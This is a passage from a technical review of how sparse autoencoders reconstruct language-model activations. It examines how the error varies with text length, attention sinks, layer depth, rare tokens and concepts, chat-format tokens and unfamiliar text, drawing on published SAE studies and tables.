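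The problem was much milder in the Llama SAEs that He and colleagues trained on texts of up to 1,024 tokens. Even at eight times that length, the error was only 12% higher. Llama represents position by rotating the queries and keys inside its attention heads instead of adding position vectors to the residual stream, so the SAE never receives an unfamiliar position vector. The longer training texts probably helped too, and the two results don't show how much each factor contributed. Anders and Bloom recommend training on longer texts, though they could not rule out that long texts are simply harder to reconstruct.

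### One SAE at three text lengths

Changing the text length can also alter an SAE's score without making its reconstructions worse. Delisle and Tan tested the released Pythia-160M SAE, which has 32 active latents at layer 6, on about 100,000 tokens at each of three lengths.

| Tokens per text | First positions, share of tokens | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
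| 128 | 0.8% | 87.6% | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 512 | 0.2% | 66.6% | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 2,049 | 0.05% | 33.0% | 0.119 | 0.178 |

Total FVU rises fivefold as texts get longer, because sinks make up a smaller share of the tokens and hide less of the error. Content FVU stays near 0.19.

If the number of sinks per text is constant, making texts four times longer should divide the ratio of PC1's variance to all other variance by four. The measured ratios are 7.1, 2.0 and 0.49, so each is close to a quarter of the one before.

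The actual length of the texts matters, not the limit the evaluator sets. Delisle and Tan also raised the limit from 128 to 512 tokens for GPT-2, but most of their Wikipedia paragraphs were short, so the average text became only 31% longer. PC1's share of the variance fell only from 96.7% to 95.6%. The ratio of PC1's variance to the remaining variance fell by 26%, close to the 24% expected if the number of sinks stayed constant.

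Leaving out the first position does not fully solve the problem, because Pythia also has sinks later in the text. With that position excluded, the Pythia-160M SAE's total FVU still more than doubles, from 0.040 at 128 tokens to 0.086 at 512.

Content FVU is slightly lower on longer texts, which seems to conflict with the finding that later tokens are harder to reconstruct. It still falls when the first positions are removed, from 0.203 at 128 tokens to 0.191 at 512. Part of the explanation may be that the steepest rise in the Gemma curves is over within about ten tokens, a small part of even a 128-token text. Later activations may also differ more from one another, as their higher intrinsic dimension might suggest. Their variance would then be larger, so the absolute error could rise while FVU stayed level or fell. Delisle and Tan did not measure error at individual positions, so the Pythia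 result does not rule out a rise like the one in Gemma and GPT-2. It does suggest that such a rise has little effect on a score averaged over a whole text.

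## Error across the depth of the model

The evidence is mixed on whether middle layers are the hardest to reconstruct, as is often said. In Qwen3-8B, the middle layer has the largest error of the three that Delisle and Tan compared. In GPT-2 small, the error peaks well after the middle layers, and in Llama-3.1-8B the middle layer has the lowest error of three. In Gemma 2 9B, the middle layer is either the easiest or the hardest, depending on whether the score includes the first principal component (PC1). The evidence better supports the claim that early layers are usually easy to reconstruct.

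### GPT-2 small, layer by layer

Gao and colleagues compared SAEs across the 12 layers of GPT-2 small. Their score is an FVU on activations of length one, so the first token can't dominate it. For the residual stream, the error is lowest in the early layers and rises with depth until it drops at the very end. (Their text puts the drop at the last layer, a figure caption at the last two.)

They also trained SAEs on what each attention or MLP block adds to the stream. For these additions in GPT-2, the error peaks around layer 6, and for attention it falls sharply at the last layer. The error for the stream itself peaks later. This is possible because whatever layer 6 adds is still in the stream at layer 9 unless another layer removes it, so the stream can keep getting harder to reconstruct after the additions start getting easier.

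The loss increase grows from each layer to the next and is largest at the last layer, even though FVU is lower there than in the layers just before it.

### Three depths in five models

Delisle and Tan ran released residual-stream SAEs on up to 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, cut into pieces of at most 128 tokens. For each of five models, the table shows one SAE from an early layer, one from a middle layer and one from a late layer, with L0 as similar as the released SAEs allow. Layer numbers start at zero. The Qwen rows leave out tokens with norms more than five times the median, because the Qwen Team removed extreme tokens from training.

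| Model and number of latents | Layer | L0 | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 16k | 9 | 114 | 0.228 | 0.236 |
| | 21 | 127 | 0.181 | 0.282 |
| | 35 | 122 | 0.251 | 0.263 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16k | 6 | 76 | 0.186 | 0.197 |
| | 12 | 82 | 0.206 | 0.257 |
| | 22 | 72 | 0.248 | 0.259 |
| Gemma 3 1B, 16k | 7 | 58 | 0.061 | 0.130 |
| | 13 | 61 | 0.124 | 0.274 |
| | 22 | 62 | 0.200 | 0.273 |
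| Llama-3.1-8B, 32k | 6 | 31 | 0.404 | 0.411 |
| | 16 | 32 | 0.371 | 0.378 |
| | 27 | 29 | 0.420 | 0.443 |
| Qwen3-8B, 64k | 7 | 50 | 0.240 | 0.247 |
| | 18 | 50 | 0.329 | 0.337 |
| | 30 | 50 | 0.284 | 0.308 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the middle layer has the lowest total FVU and the highest content FVU. L0 is not perfectly matched across the SAEs, but the middle layer's SAE has the most active latents, which should lower its error. For SAEs with 131,000 latents, the content ranking is the same, at 0.180, 0.272 and 0.232, but the early and middle layers tie on total FVU.

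In the two smaller Gemma models, total FVU rises steadily with depth, and more than triples in Gemma 3 1B. Content FVU rises from the early layer to the middle one and then stays level, so neither score has a clear middle peak. These Gemma 3 SAEs are labelled "medium", which means a target L0 of 30 to 60, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

Qwen3-8B provides the best evidence for a middle peak, because both scores agree and every SAE has the same number of active latents. The peak also appears with 100 active latents. In Llama-3.1-8B, both scores show the opposite pattern, and SAEs with four times as many latents rank the layers the same way. However, Llama's layers differ only slightly. The highest content FVU is 17% above the lowest, while in Gemma 3 1B the middle layer has twice the error of the early one.

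Early layers have the lowest content error in every model except Llama, as they do in GPT-2. This affects everyday use of the Gemma 3 SAEs because, although the release covers every layer, Google DeepMind offers the widest choice of SAEs at four depths (25%, 50%, 65% and 85%) and recommends these for finding latents tied to a behaviour. In the 1B model, the SAEs at 50% and 85% depth miss about twice as much of the content variance as those at 25%.

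Three layers per model are too few to locate a peak precisely, and each row is a single SAE, so small differences may be noise. The chosen layers are unlikely to be unusual, at least in Gemma 2, because Lieberum and colleagues plotted error against L0 for more layers of both models and describe the results as consistent and smoothly varying with depth. The short texts are a bigger concern, because if middle layers hold more information from earlier in the text, 128 tokens may be too few to show their full error.

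Published profiles can also differ from this table because they use a different formula for explained variance. He et al. define it for the Llama SAEs as 1 − ‖x − x̂‖²/‖x‖², without subtracting the mean activation. Suppose the mean accounts for half of the squared norm at one layer and a tenth at another, and the FVU is 0.3 at both. Their formula gives 85% explained variance at the first layer and 73% at the second, so a profile across layers partly reflects the size of the mean.

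### PC1 across the layers

Massive activations appear after an early MLP and mostly disappear near the end of the model, so PC1's share of the variance changes greatly with depth. Delisle and Tan measured this share throughout Pythia-160M, on all tokens. The last column gives the calculated total FVU of a hypothetical SAE that reconstructs PC1 perfectly and has a content FVU of 0.2 at every layer.

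| Pythia-160M | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU of the imaginary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | 0.190 |
| Layer 0 | 9.8% | 0.180 |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 0.158 |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 0.081 |
| Layer 3 | 92.7% | 0.015 |
| Layer 6 | 92.4% | 0.015 |
| Layer 9 | 78.1% | 0.044 |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 0.109 |
| Layer 11 | 64.0% | 0.072 |
| After final normalisation | 6.0% | 0.188 |

An SAE that is equally good at every layer would seem twelve times better in the middle of the model than at the start. When an SAE reconstructs the attention sinks badly, as at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, it instead seems terrible at the layers with massive activations.

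Training creates this pattern, since PC1 never held more than about 5% of the variance in three copies of Pythia-160M with random weights. In the larger Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds 94% of the variance at layer 3, 93% at layer 12 and 11% at layer 23, the last layer. The rise from 45% to 64% at the end of Pythia-160M is harder to explain. PC1 at the last layer may be a different direction from the one the early MLP wrote.

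The sinks are not the whole story in Gemma 2 9B. Error along PC1 can't be negative, so its share of the variance must be at least

1 − FVU_total / FVU_content

The scores are 4% at layer 9, 36% at layer 21 and 5% at layer 35. All four released SAEs that Delisle and Tan tested at layer 21 give 36%, so that value is a property of the layer and not of one dictionary. BOS can't be responsible, because these scores appear to exclude it. When BOS is included, PC1 accounts for 97% of the middle layer's variance in Llama-3.1-8B, while the same calculation on the released SAEs gives a minimum of 2%.

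A single direction therefore accounts for over a third of the variance at the middle of Gemma 2 9B, even on ordinary tokens. It could come from a few other tokens with massive activations, or from something all tokens share to varying degrees, such as their position in the text. Delisle and Tan found evidence that PC1 holds little information about the text, but they computed PC1 with BOS included, so theirs may be a different direction. If the direction found on ordinary tokens does hold information about the text, leaving it out of the score is hard to justify, and the case that the middle layer is the hardest to reconstruct becomes weaker.

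In Qwen3-8B, PC1 holds 3% of the variance at layers 7 and 18 and 8% at layer 30 after the extreme tokens are removed. Including or excluding PC1 therefore makes little difference, so the model's middle peak must have another cause.

### More features, or worse SAEs?

One explanation is that middle layers represent more features at once. An early activation is mostly the token's embedding plus a little context. By the middle of the model, attention has brought in much more context, and near the end the model needs only what helps predict the next token. Gao and colleagues followed this reasoning when they chose layer 8 of GPT-2 small and a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4, where they expected many features without too much specialisation in predicting the next token. In GPT-2, simple token patterns explained the latents of early layers best, while the latents of later layers were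 better at detecting concepts such as sentiment.

The Gemma 2 9B SAEs offer some indirect support. Increasing the dictionary from 16,000 to 131,000 latents lowers content FVU by about 37% at layer 9, 20% at layer 21 and 28% at layer 35, after adjusting for small differences in L0. A larger dictionary should help most where activations come from a limited set of tokens and short phrases, which it can partly memorise, and least where each activation is a new combination of many features. The smaller reduction at layer 21 suggests that activations in the middle layer are such combinations.

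The gap can also be expressed in active latents. At layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, doubling L0 lowers content FVU by about 16%. If that rate continued, the SAE with 16,000 latents would need roughly 260 active latents to match the error at layer 9, where 114 are enough. In Qwen3-8B, the layer 18 SAE would need around 170 to match the layer 7 SAE with 50. The higher numbers don't necessarily mean that the later layers have more features, because a dictionary whose directions fit the model's features poorly would also need extra latents, and nobody has an independent count of the features at each layer to compare with.

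Llama is the main problem for this explanation, because its middle layers should also hold more features, yet error is higher in its early layers. Uneven training might explain this. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs on early layers need noticeably more tokens to converge, but Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs of a given size on the same number of tokens at every layer. If early SAEs are less well trained than the rest, their measured error is too high. Longer training would then widen the gap between early and middle layers in Gemma and Qwen, and might reverse their ranking in Llama.

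In Pythia-1.4B, two SAEs trained with different seeds share 30% of their latents at layer 3, compared with 63% at layer 12 and 65% at layer 23. Unfinished training could explain the low overlap at layer 3, but so could early activations that a dictionary can break up in many equally good ways.

In Llama, however, the early layer's content error is 9% higher than the middle layer's with 32,000 latents and 5% higher with 128,000. Larger dictionaries take longer to train, so if incomplete training caused the gap, it should have grown. But extra latents help early layers more, which may have masked this effect, and the released SAEs can't be used to separate the two effects.

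Dead latents, which never activate, are a less promising explanation, although they matter in extreme cases. Up to 90% of the latents in some of Gao and colleagues' SAEs were dead when no countermeasures were used, and the error was substantially higher. Countermeasures reduced the share of dead latents to 7% even in their largest SAE. Dead latents were rarely a problem for He and colleagues, who aimed for about 10% of latents to stay inactive over 100,000 tokens, a figure that includes latents for very rare features.

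A difference of that size in dead latents between layers would hardly affect the error. At layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, using eight times as many latents reduces content FVU by 20%. If the error follows a power law in the number of latents, as Gao and colleagues found, losing a tenth of the latents would raise content FVU by about 1%. Dead latents could explain why layer 21 has 19% more content error than layer 9 only if about four fifths of layer 21's dictionary were dead.

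The way researchers set sparsity can by itself produce a peak in error at the middle layers. In the Gemma 2 SAEs, activations are scaled to a mean squared norm of 1 at every layer, and using a latent with activation f lowers the loss only if f² is greater than the sparsity penalty λ. Suppose that at a middle layer, one component shared by all tokens makes up half of the squared norm. After scaling, each remaining f² is half as large as it would be at a layer without that component. The same λ then acts like a penalty twice as large, so the SAE uses fewer latents and misses more of the content.

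Comparing layers at a fixed λ produces this effect, but matching L0 removes most of it from the table. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues changed the penalty so that it grows with the squared distance between the number of active latents and a target, and L0 is almost the same at all three depths. In Qwen3-8B, where L0 is fixed, the middle peak remains. A larger number of features is therefore the most plausible of these explanations for Qwen and Gemma, but the case for it rests mostly on ruling out the others.

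### Residual stream, attention output and MLP output

In both Gemma collections, SAEs on attention and MLP outputs have about the same FVU as those on the residual stream but raise the loss less. Lieberum and colleagues support their bottleneck explanation by showing that, even without an SAE, replacing the residual stream with its mean harms the model's predictions far more than doing the same to the output of one attention or MLP block.

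If replacing a single block's output with its mean, which has an FVU of 1, does limited harm, then replacing it with an SAE reconstruction that has an FVU of 0.2 can't do much harm either. For example, if an MLP's output has 2% of the residual stream's squared norm and the SAE misses a fifth of it, the error is only 0.4% of the stream's squared norm. An SAE that misses a fifth of the stream itself leaves an error 50 times as large.

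For Llama, by contrast, He and colleagues report that their residual-stream SAEs generally did better than those at other sites on L0, explained variance and loss increase. They suggest that several layers may build a feature together. For example, four layers might each contribute 1 to a feature that reaches 4 in the residual stream. With a penalty of λ = 1.5 per active latent, an SAE on the stream would include the feature because 4² is greater than 1.5, while an SAE on any single layer's output would leave it out because 1² is less. McDougall and colleagues give the same idea as a reason for training some dictionaries on several layers at once.

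This could explain a difference in explained variance, but it seems unlikely to explain the loss increase. A block's SAE would have to raise the loss more than an SAE on the whole stream, and the comparison with mean activations suggests it could hardly do so. The two groups also reconstruct different things. The Gemma SAEs for attention use the heads' outputs before the model combines them into one vector, and those for MLPs use outputs that the model has already normalised, which gives every token a similar length. Llama has no normalisation at that point, so its MLP outputs can differ much more in length from token to token. He and colleagues' formula for explained variance also favours any site with a large mean activation. Training both kinds of SAE on one model and scoring them with one formula would show how much of the disagreement is real.

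### The last layers

A moderate reconstruction error at the end of the model can raise its loss substantially. Delisle and Tan inserted SAE reconstructions into Pythia-1.4B on the same text, and the model's loss was 3.25 at layer 3, 3.23 at layer 12 and 3.67 at layer 23, the last layer. The model's normal loss on this text is the same in all three cases, so the reconstruction at layer 23 increased it by 0.44 more than the one at layer 12. Massive activations can't explain the difference, because SAEs trained with PC1 removed gave almost the same losses.

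Unlike GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B shows no steady rise with depth, since layer 3 is slightly worse than layer 12. Both models show a very large increase at the end. Later layers may not use the part of the activation where a mid-model error falls, or may dilute the error with what they add, but an error at the end directly affects the next-token probabilities.

The last layer also gave clearly worse results when He and colleagues applied their SAEs, trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, to conversations with its chat version. This held for SAEs of both sizes. At the other 31 layers, they found no significant rise in L0 or in how much the SAEs raised the loss. At layer 15, for example, one SAE raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model but by only 0.090 in the chat model, which they attribute to chat text being more robust to errors. They don't explain the last-layer result, but chat training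 teaches a model to produce different text, so its activations plausibly change most just before the output.

Gao and colleagues also tried the last layer of GPT-2 small and found the results qualitatively worse than at layer 8, even though reconstruction error decreases at the end of the model.

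## Rare tokens, rare concepts and unfamiliar text

SAE training minimises an average over tokens, so reconstructing anything that seldom occurs lowers the loss only a little. If a latent is active on a fraction p of tokens and removes squared error a² each time, it lowers the mean loss by p·a². A latent that is active on one token in 100, with a² = 1, lowers the loss by 0.01. A latent that is active on one token in a million lowers it by only 0.0001, even with a² = 100.

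Rare latents are at a disadvantage because the limited size of the dictionary forces a choice between latents, not because of the sparsity penalty. In a JumpReLU SAE, the penalty λ applies only when a latent is active, which is also when the latent reduces error. If a latent is active with frequency p and removes a² of squared error each time, its net gain is p(a² − λ), which is positive at any frequency if a² is greater than λ. A rare concept also has to compete with existing latents. For example, a latent for one species of orchid can only remove the error that remains after the latents for flowers and Latin names.

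Short training makes the problem worse. A feature that appears once per million tokens occurs about 500 times in 500 million tokens, but only about five times in the 5 million that Delisle and Tan used to train each of their SAEs, which is hardly enough to learn a direction from.

A token can be rare in itself, like an unusual surname, or it can be common but appear in a rare context, like "bank" in a treatise on medieval river law. A whole text can also be unlike the SAE's training data, even if every word in it is common and the language model predicts that kind of text well. Researchers have measured SAE error directly for rare tokens and for some unfamiliar text, but the evidence for common tokens in rare contexts is almost entirely indirect.

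### Rare tokens

The most direct measurement for rare tokens comes from *Tokenized SAEs*. Dooms and Wilhelm ran GPT-2 small on single tokens, each preceded only by BOS, and compared the squared error of Bloom's SAEs with each token's frequency in OpenWebText. At layers 5, 8 and 11, the error fell as frequency rose. The trend was weaker among the 92,000 most common token pairs, probably because these pairs consist of common tokens.

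Dooms and Wilhelm attribute the pattern to repetition in the training data. Every training text supplies one activation that depends on a single token, one that depends on two, and so on. Many short phrases occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary phrase. Recent words also still strongly influence activations deep in the model. In GPT-2 small, keeping only the last three tokens of a text usually gives an activation similar to the original.

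The dictionary reflects this repetition. At layer 8, 76% of the latents respond to some token on its own, and Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that between 35% and 45% mainly reconstruct common single tokens. Very common tokens have their own latents (one responds to "told", another to "example"), while less common ones share a latent with tokens of similar meaning. Sharing leaves an error because a latent has only one direction. If three tokens have activations of equal length with pairwise cosines of 0.8, the best single direction leaves 13% of their squared norm unexplained. Other latents can reconstruct the rest, but each one makes the code less sparse.

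To relieve the dictionary of this work, Dooms and Wilhelm added a lookup table with one learned vector for every token in the vocabulary:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_lookup(t)

Here t is the current token. Its vector starts as the token's activation when only BOS precedes it, and training then adjusts it. The encoder is unchanged, and the lookup uses no active latents.

At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, SAEs with the table used about 25% fewer active latents to match the reconstruction quality of ordinary SAEs. In Pythia-1.4B, the table reduced the loss increase from 7.6% to 4.5% of the model's normal loss at layer 12, from 8.1% to 5.5% at layer 16, and from 15.5% to 12.1% at layer 20. The Pythia SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens, so longer training might narrow these gaps, though they showed no sign of narrowing.

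Rare tokens should benefit most from the table, since each token gets its own vector no matter how rarely it occurs. However, the results are averages over all tokens, so they do not confirm this. The original error measurement uses absolute squared error, so differences in norm between common and rare tokens could explain part of the trend. It also tests each token alone after BOS. In the middle of a paragraph, attention has added a good deal of context to the activation, and the token itself may matter less to the error.

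### Rare concepts

Anthropic tested whether rare concepts have latents, using SAEs with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers gave the model a phrase naming a concept, such as a particular physicist, and took the five most active latents on the final token. The model wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough when asked, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them.

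How often a concept appeared in the training data largely determined whether it had a latent. Chemical elements that were mentioned often almost always had one, while rarely mentioned elements usually did not. The pattern was similar for cities, animals and foods. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. The largest dictionary used only about 12 million of its 34 million latents, so the chance was even at a little under one occurrence in 12 million.

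This agrees with the frequency argument if concepts roughly follow Zipf's law, where the thousandth most common item is a thousand times rarer than the most common. Doubling the number of latents in use then extends the dictionary to concepts half as common as the rarest it covered before.

Larger dictionaries use some of their extra latents for new concepts and others to split concepts that smaller dictionaries already represent. The 4-million SAE had a group of latents for earthquakes with no counterpart in the 1-million SAE. But a single San Francisco latent in the 1-million SAE also became two in the 4-million SAE and eleven in the 34-million one. This happens because splitting a common concept can reduce average error as much as adding a rare one. If San Francisco comes up on one token in 10,000 and a more specific latent removes an extra squared error of 1 each time, that latent reduces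 the average squared error per token by 0.0001, the same as the one-in-a-million latent with a² = 100.

The Claude test has some weaknesses. The researchers counted exact word matches, so they credited the element lead with every use of "lead" as a verb. The SAEs' training data also closely resembled the model's own, so a rare element may lack a latent because the model itself represents it poorly. Most importantly, the test looked for latents and didn't measure reconstruction error. An SAE without a latent for a particular borough might still reconstruct the borough's activations quite well from latents for London, local government and place names.

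Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used artificial activations to avoid the uncertainty about what a model represents. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by summing an average of 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so they could in principle have found every direction. In the more realistic version of the test, the directions' frequencies ranged from about one in 16 activations to one in 316,000.

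The SAEs in that version explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true directions, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size) recovered between 7% and 9%. The recovered directions were almost exclusively the most frequent ones. This failure is hard to see in a pooled score because, given the range of frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the rarer half of the directions should account for less than 1% of all activations. An SAE could miss all 1,600 of them and lose less than about 1% of the variance.

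Rarity explains only part of the failure, because three of the four SAE types also failed when every direction was equally common. In that test, BatchTopK recovered only three of 3,200 directions, while TopK recovered 99.9%. TopK's drop from 99.9% to 43% when frequencies varied is the clearest evidence that frequency matters, since nothing else seems to have prevented TopK from finding the directions. The artificial task is also more crowded than usual, with 20 directions active in 100 dimensions, compared with 50 latents for 4,096 dimensions in Qwen3-8B.

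In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language-model activations but forced each latent's direction to stay close to a random starting point. These SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary ones. If nearly random directions can do this well, an SAE can probably reconstruct much of a rare concept from unrelated latents, so a concept without its own latent may not cause a large error.

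Image models provide a small example of a concept too rare for an SAE to learn well. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) looked for the latent that best matched each labelled attribute in a collection of bird photographs. For purple underparts, the paper shows four retrieved images, none of which has the attribute. Very few birds in the collection have purple underparts, so the SAE had little to learn from.

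The obvious remedy is to train on text where the rare concept is more common. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) starts from a general SAE and continues training it on text from one domain, such as toxic language. If a concept occurs once per million tokens in general text and once per thousand in the chosen domain, the gain from giving it a latent rises a thousandfold, from 0.0001 to 0.1 when a² = 100.

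As Shu and colleagues describe, the method can also replace the average loss with a tilted one, which puts more weight on the worst reconstructions. The standard form of a tilted loss is

(1/t) log( (1/N) Σ_i exp(t ℓ_i) )

where ℓ_i is the loss on token i, N is the number of tokens in the batch, and t sets the strength of the tilt. Take 99 tokens with a loss of 1 and one token with a loss of 11. The average is 1.1, but with t = 1 the tilted loss is 6.4, and the single bad token receives more than 99% of the weight in training. This helps rare concepts only if they are the ones with the largest errors. The tilt responds to error, not to rarity, so a few attention sinks with enormous norms could take over the loss unless the researcher removes or rescales them.

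### Common tokens in rare contexts

A table from an experiment on GPT-2 small seemed at first to show that SAE errors affect the model's predictions most on rare tokens. The experiment's main result, as summarised in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), was that SAE reconstructions disturb predictions more than random vectors with errors of the same size. The table listed the 20 tokens with the largest average gap between these two disturbances at layer 6, among tokens that occurred at least five times. Many of them looked unusual, and a reader suggested in the discussion that the model might not know much about them.

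The experimenter replied that he had suspected the same thing, but that the correlation between a token's frequency and its gap was about zero. The apparent pattern was a sampling effect. Suppose the gap varies between occurrences with a standard deviation of 1. The average over five occurrences then has a standard error of 0.45, while the average over 5,000 has a standard error of 0.014. Rare tokens will therefore fill both the top and the bottom of a ranking by average gap, even if every token has the same true average.

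This doesn't contradict the finding that SAEs reconstruct rare tokens with more error. The experiment compared the SAE's reconstructions with random vectors that had equally large errors, which removes the effect of error size. A rare token could have twice the error of a common one and still show the same gap.

The experiment suggests that context matters more than the token itself. The gap varied widely between occurrences of the same token, and the best predictor of a large gap at one layer was a large gap at other layers. Certain passages are evidently hard to represent throughout the model. It is less clear that rarity is the reason, because larger SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. That would be surprising if the failures came only from concepts that a larger dictionary could cover.

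Typing errors can make contexts rare without introducing rare tokens. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small GPT-2 model on TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-4. Their model treats each character as a token, so a misspelled word still consists of familiar tokens in an unfamiliar order. They trained SAEs on the same clean stories, then changed one character in some or all of the words. When every word had a typo, the number of different latents active over a text rose by nearly 30% at layer 6.

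Whether the reconstruction error rose as much is hard to determine, because Suresh and colleagues combine error and activity in what they call an energy score:

‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ_i f_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

Here s is the median squared error on the training text, f_i is the activation of latent i, and p_i is the fraction of training examples on which that latent is active. The second term is large when rarely used latents are strongly active. With typos in half the words, the average score rose from 527.9 to 568.7. The error term is about 1 for a typical token in the training text, so tripling the error would have added only about 2 of the 41 points. Nearly all of the rise must therefore come from the second term, unless the error grew far more than that.

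The SAEs in this experiment used an L1 penalty. In a TopK SAE, the same typos would probably show up as additional error instead.

SAEs may also cover rare contexts poorly because reconstructing individual tokens rewards them for tracking wording. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) compared an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3.5-9B with one that reconstructs the average activation of a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. Both had 65,536 latents and trained on the same billion tokens. In random samples of 1,000 latents, 17.2% of the ordinary SAE's latents represented a concept that could not be reduced to a surface pattern such as a fixed phrase, compared with 34.8% for the passage-level SAE.

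The difference was even larger in a practical test, in which Wang and colleagues used the SAEs to find places where a model's reasoning changes course, after removing giveaway words such as "wait". The passage-level SAE found 66% of them, while the two token-level SAEs each found less than 5%. This fits the idea that an ordinary dictionary uses much of its capacity on frequent words and has little left for a meaning that can be worded in many ways. But averaging a passage blurs its wording before the SAE receives it, so the two reconstruction tasks are too different for this result to be evidence about error.

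A direct measurement would have to relate the error on a token to the rarity of its context. Researchers would need to measure how similar a context is to those in the training data. Counting exact repetitions won't work, because almost every context longer than a few words occurs only once.

### Which kinds of text are hardest?

The Gemma 2 SAEs were trained on the same mostly English mixture of text as the original Gemma models. When they were tested on the Pile, a public collection of texts sorted by source, the loss increase varied widely between sources. It was smallest on a set of automatically generated mathematics problems and largest on Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages. This is probably because the mathematics problems are formulaic and the SAEs had little training on languages other than English.

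The frequency argument also applies to whole languages. If 1% of the training text is French, a latent useful only in French is worth a hundredth of what it would be if all the text were French. The words in Europarl are not rare in their own languages, so the difficulty with Europarl text comes from the SAE's training data.

But these results measure increases in loss, not reconstruction error. In a formulaic problem, many next tokens are almost certain, so the model may predict them correctly even from a poor reconstruction. The sources could rank differently by FVU.

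The two measures can diverge on chat text. When researchers applied SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to replies written by its chat version, the loss increase was almost as small as with SAEs trained on the chat version, but the difference in FVU was noticeably larger. One explanation is that chat training mostly strengthens or weakens features the base model already has, and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. SAEs trained on the base version would miss the new features, which would raise FVU but hardly affect the loss.

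On users' messages, the base SAEs sometimes lowered the loss. Chat training teaches a model to write good replies, not to predict what users will type, so a reconstruction that omits some of the effects of chat training can make the model better at predicting users' messages. The lower loss therefore doesn't mean that the reconstruction is perfect.

### Chat-format tokens

Chat models separate conversation turns with special formatting tokens, which ordinary web text does not contain. *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye et al., 2025) measured the error on these tokens separately, using 5,000 conversations and SAEs trained in three ways. The first group was trained on the Pile, cut into blocks of 2,048 tokens. The second was trained on conversations joined into blocks of the same length. The third was trained on conversations processed one at a time, the method the paper proposes. Every SAE was trained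 on about 41 million tokens.

The table shows the squared error on special tokens divided by the squared error on all tokens, calculated from published results for SAEs with an L1 penalty. A value of 1 means the SAE reconstructs special tokens as well as the average token.

| Chat model and layer | Trained on the Pile | Joined conversations | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 4 | 61 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
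| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 18 | 9.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 25 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

SAEs trained on the Pile do much worse on special tokens than on others, and training on conversations removes most or all of the difference, except at layer 4 of Llama. (The table omits the JumpReLU SAEs from the same experiment. At most layers their errors were hundreds or thousands of times smaller, which suggests that they used far more active latents.)

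Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of their method to keeping conversations separate. When texts are joined into a block, tokens can attend to an unrelated earlier conversation, which adds noise to training. In their results, however, the choice of text seems to matter more. At layer 18 of Qwen, switching from the Pile to joined conversations reduced the error on special tokens by a factor of 13, and separating the conversations reduced it by a further factor of 1.8.

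Some of this error probably comes from attention sinks rather than unfamiliarity. The errors are absolute, and a conversation usually opens with a formatting token, which can have a very large norm because of its position. The ratio of 61 occurs at layer 4 of Qwen2.5-7B, near the layers where that model produces its massive activations. Sinks could also explain part of the benefit of keeping conversations separate, because the SAE then trains on a formatting token in first position for every conversation, while joined conversations have only one first position per 2,048 tokens. Reporting the error without the first few tokens would separate the two causes.

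### Tokens left out of training

The same complication affects a test on tokens that the SAE never encountered during training. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a post by chanind-goodfire for the interpretability company Goodfire, describes BatchTopK SAEs that were trained without the first position of each text and later tested on it. On Gemma-2-2B, an SAE with 32,768 latents had 2.8 times as much error on the excluded tokens as on ordinary ones. With 131,072 latents, the ratio rose to 17.3.

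The excluded activations had nearly 14 times the norm of ordinary ones. If the errors are absolute, an SAE with the same relative error on both would have a ratio of about 190, so the measured ratios do not show that the SAEs have a higher relative error on the excluded tokens. The rise with dictionary size is more informative because the norms stay the same. It suggests that a larger dictionary fits the tokens it trains on more closely and reconstructs others less well. More training seems to have a similar effect. In another set of SAEs with 32,768 latents, the ratio rose from 8 after 114 million tokens to 147 after 909 million. However, these SAEs stored part of the training state in 8 bits, which itself harms the reconstruction of large activations.

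The post also includes a group of excluded tokens with norms below the ordinary level. On these tokens, SAEs trained at low precision had between 0.94 and 1.24 times the error of an SAE trained at full precision. The post concludes that novelty alone does not make SAEs fail, but the comparison only measures the effect of numerical precision. It does not establish that a full-precision SAE reconstructs unfamiliar tokens with normal activation norms as well as familiar ones.

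Standard benchmarks can miss failures of this kind. Storing part of the training state in 8 bits multiplied the error on the excluded Gemma tokens by 23, but it made no statistically significant difference on a benchmark of 113 classification tasks that chanind-goodfire ran on the same kinds of SAEs.

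## What the leftover part contains

A larger dictionary could add a latent for a rare surname that has none. But some of the SAE error may be impossible to express as a sum of a few directions, and adding latents would not remove that part. Gao and colleagues raised this possibility because a power law in the number of latents fitted their errors best when they added a constant, which implies a minimum error that more latents would not remove. They suggested that activations may contain a dense component, such as Gaussian noise.

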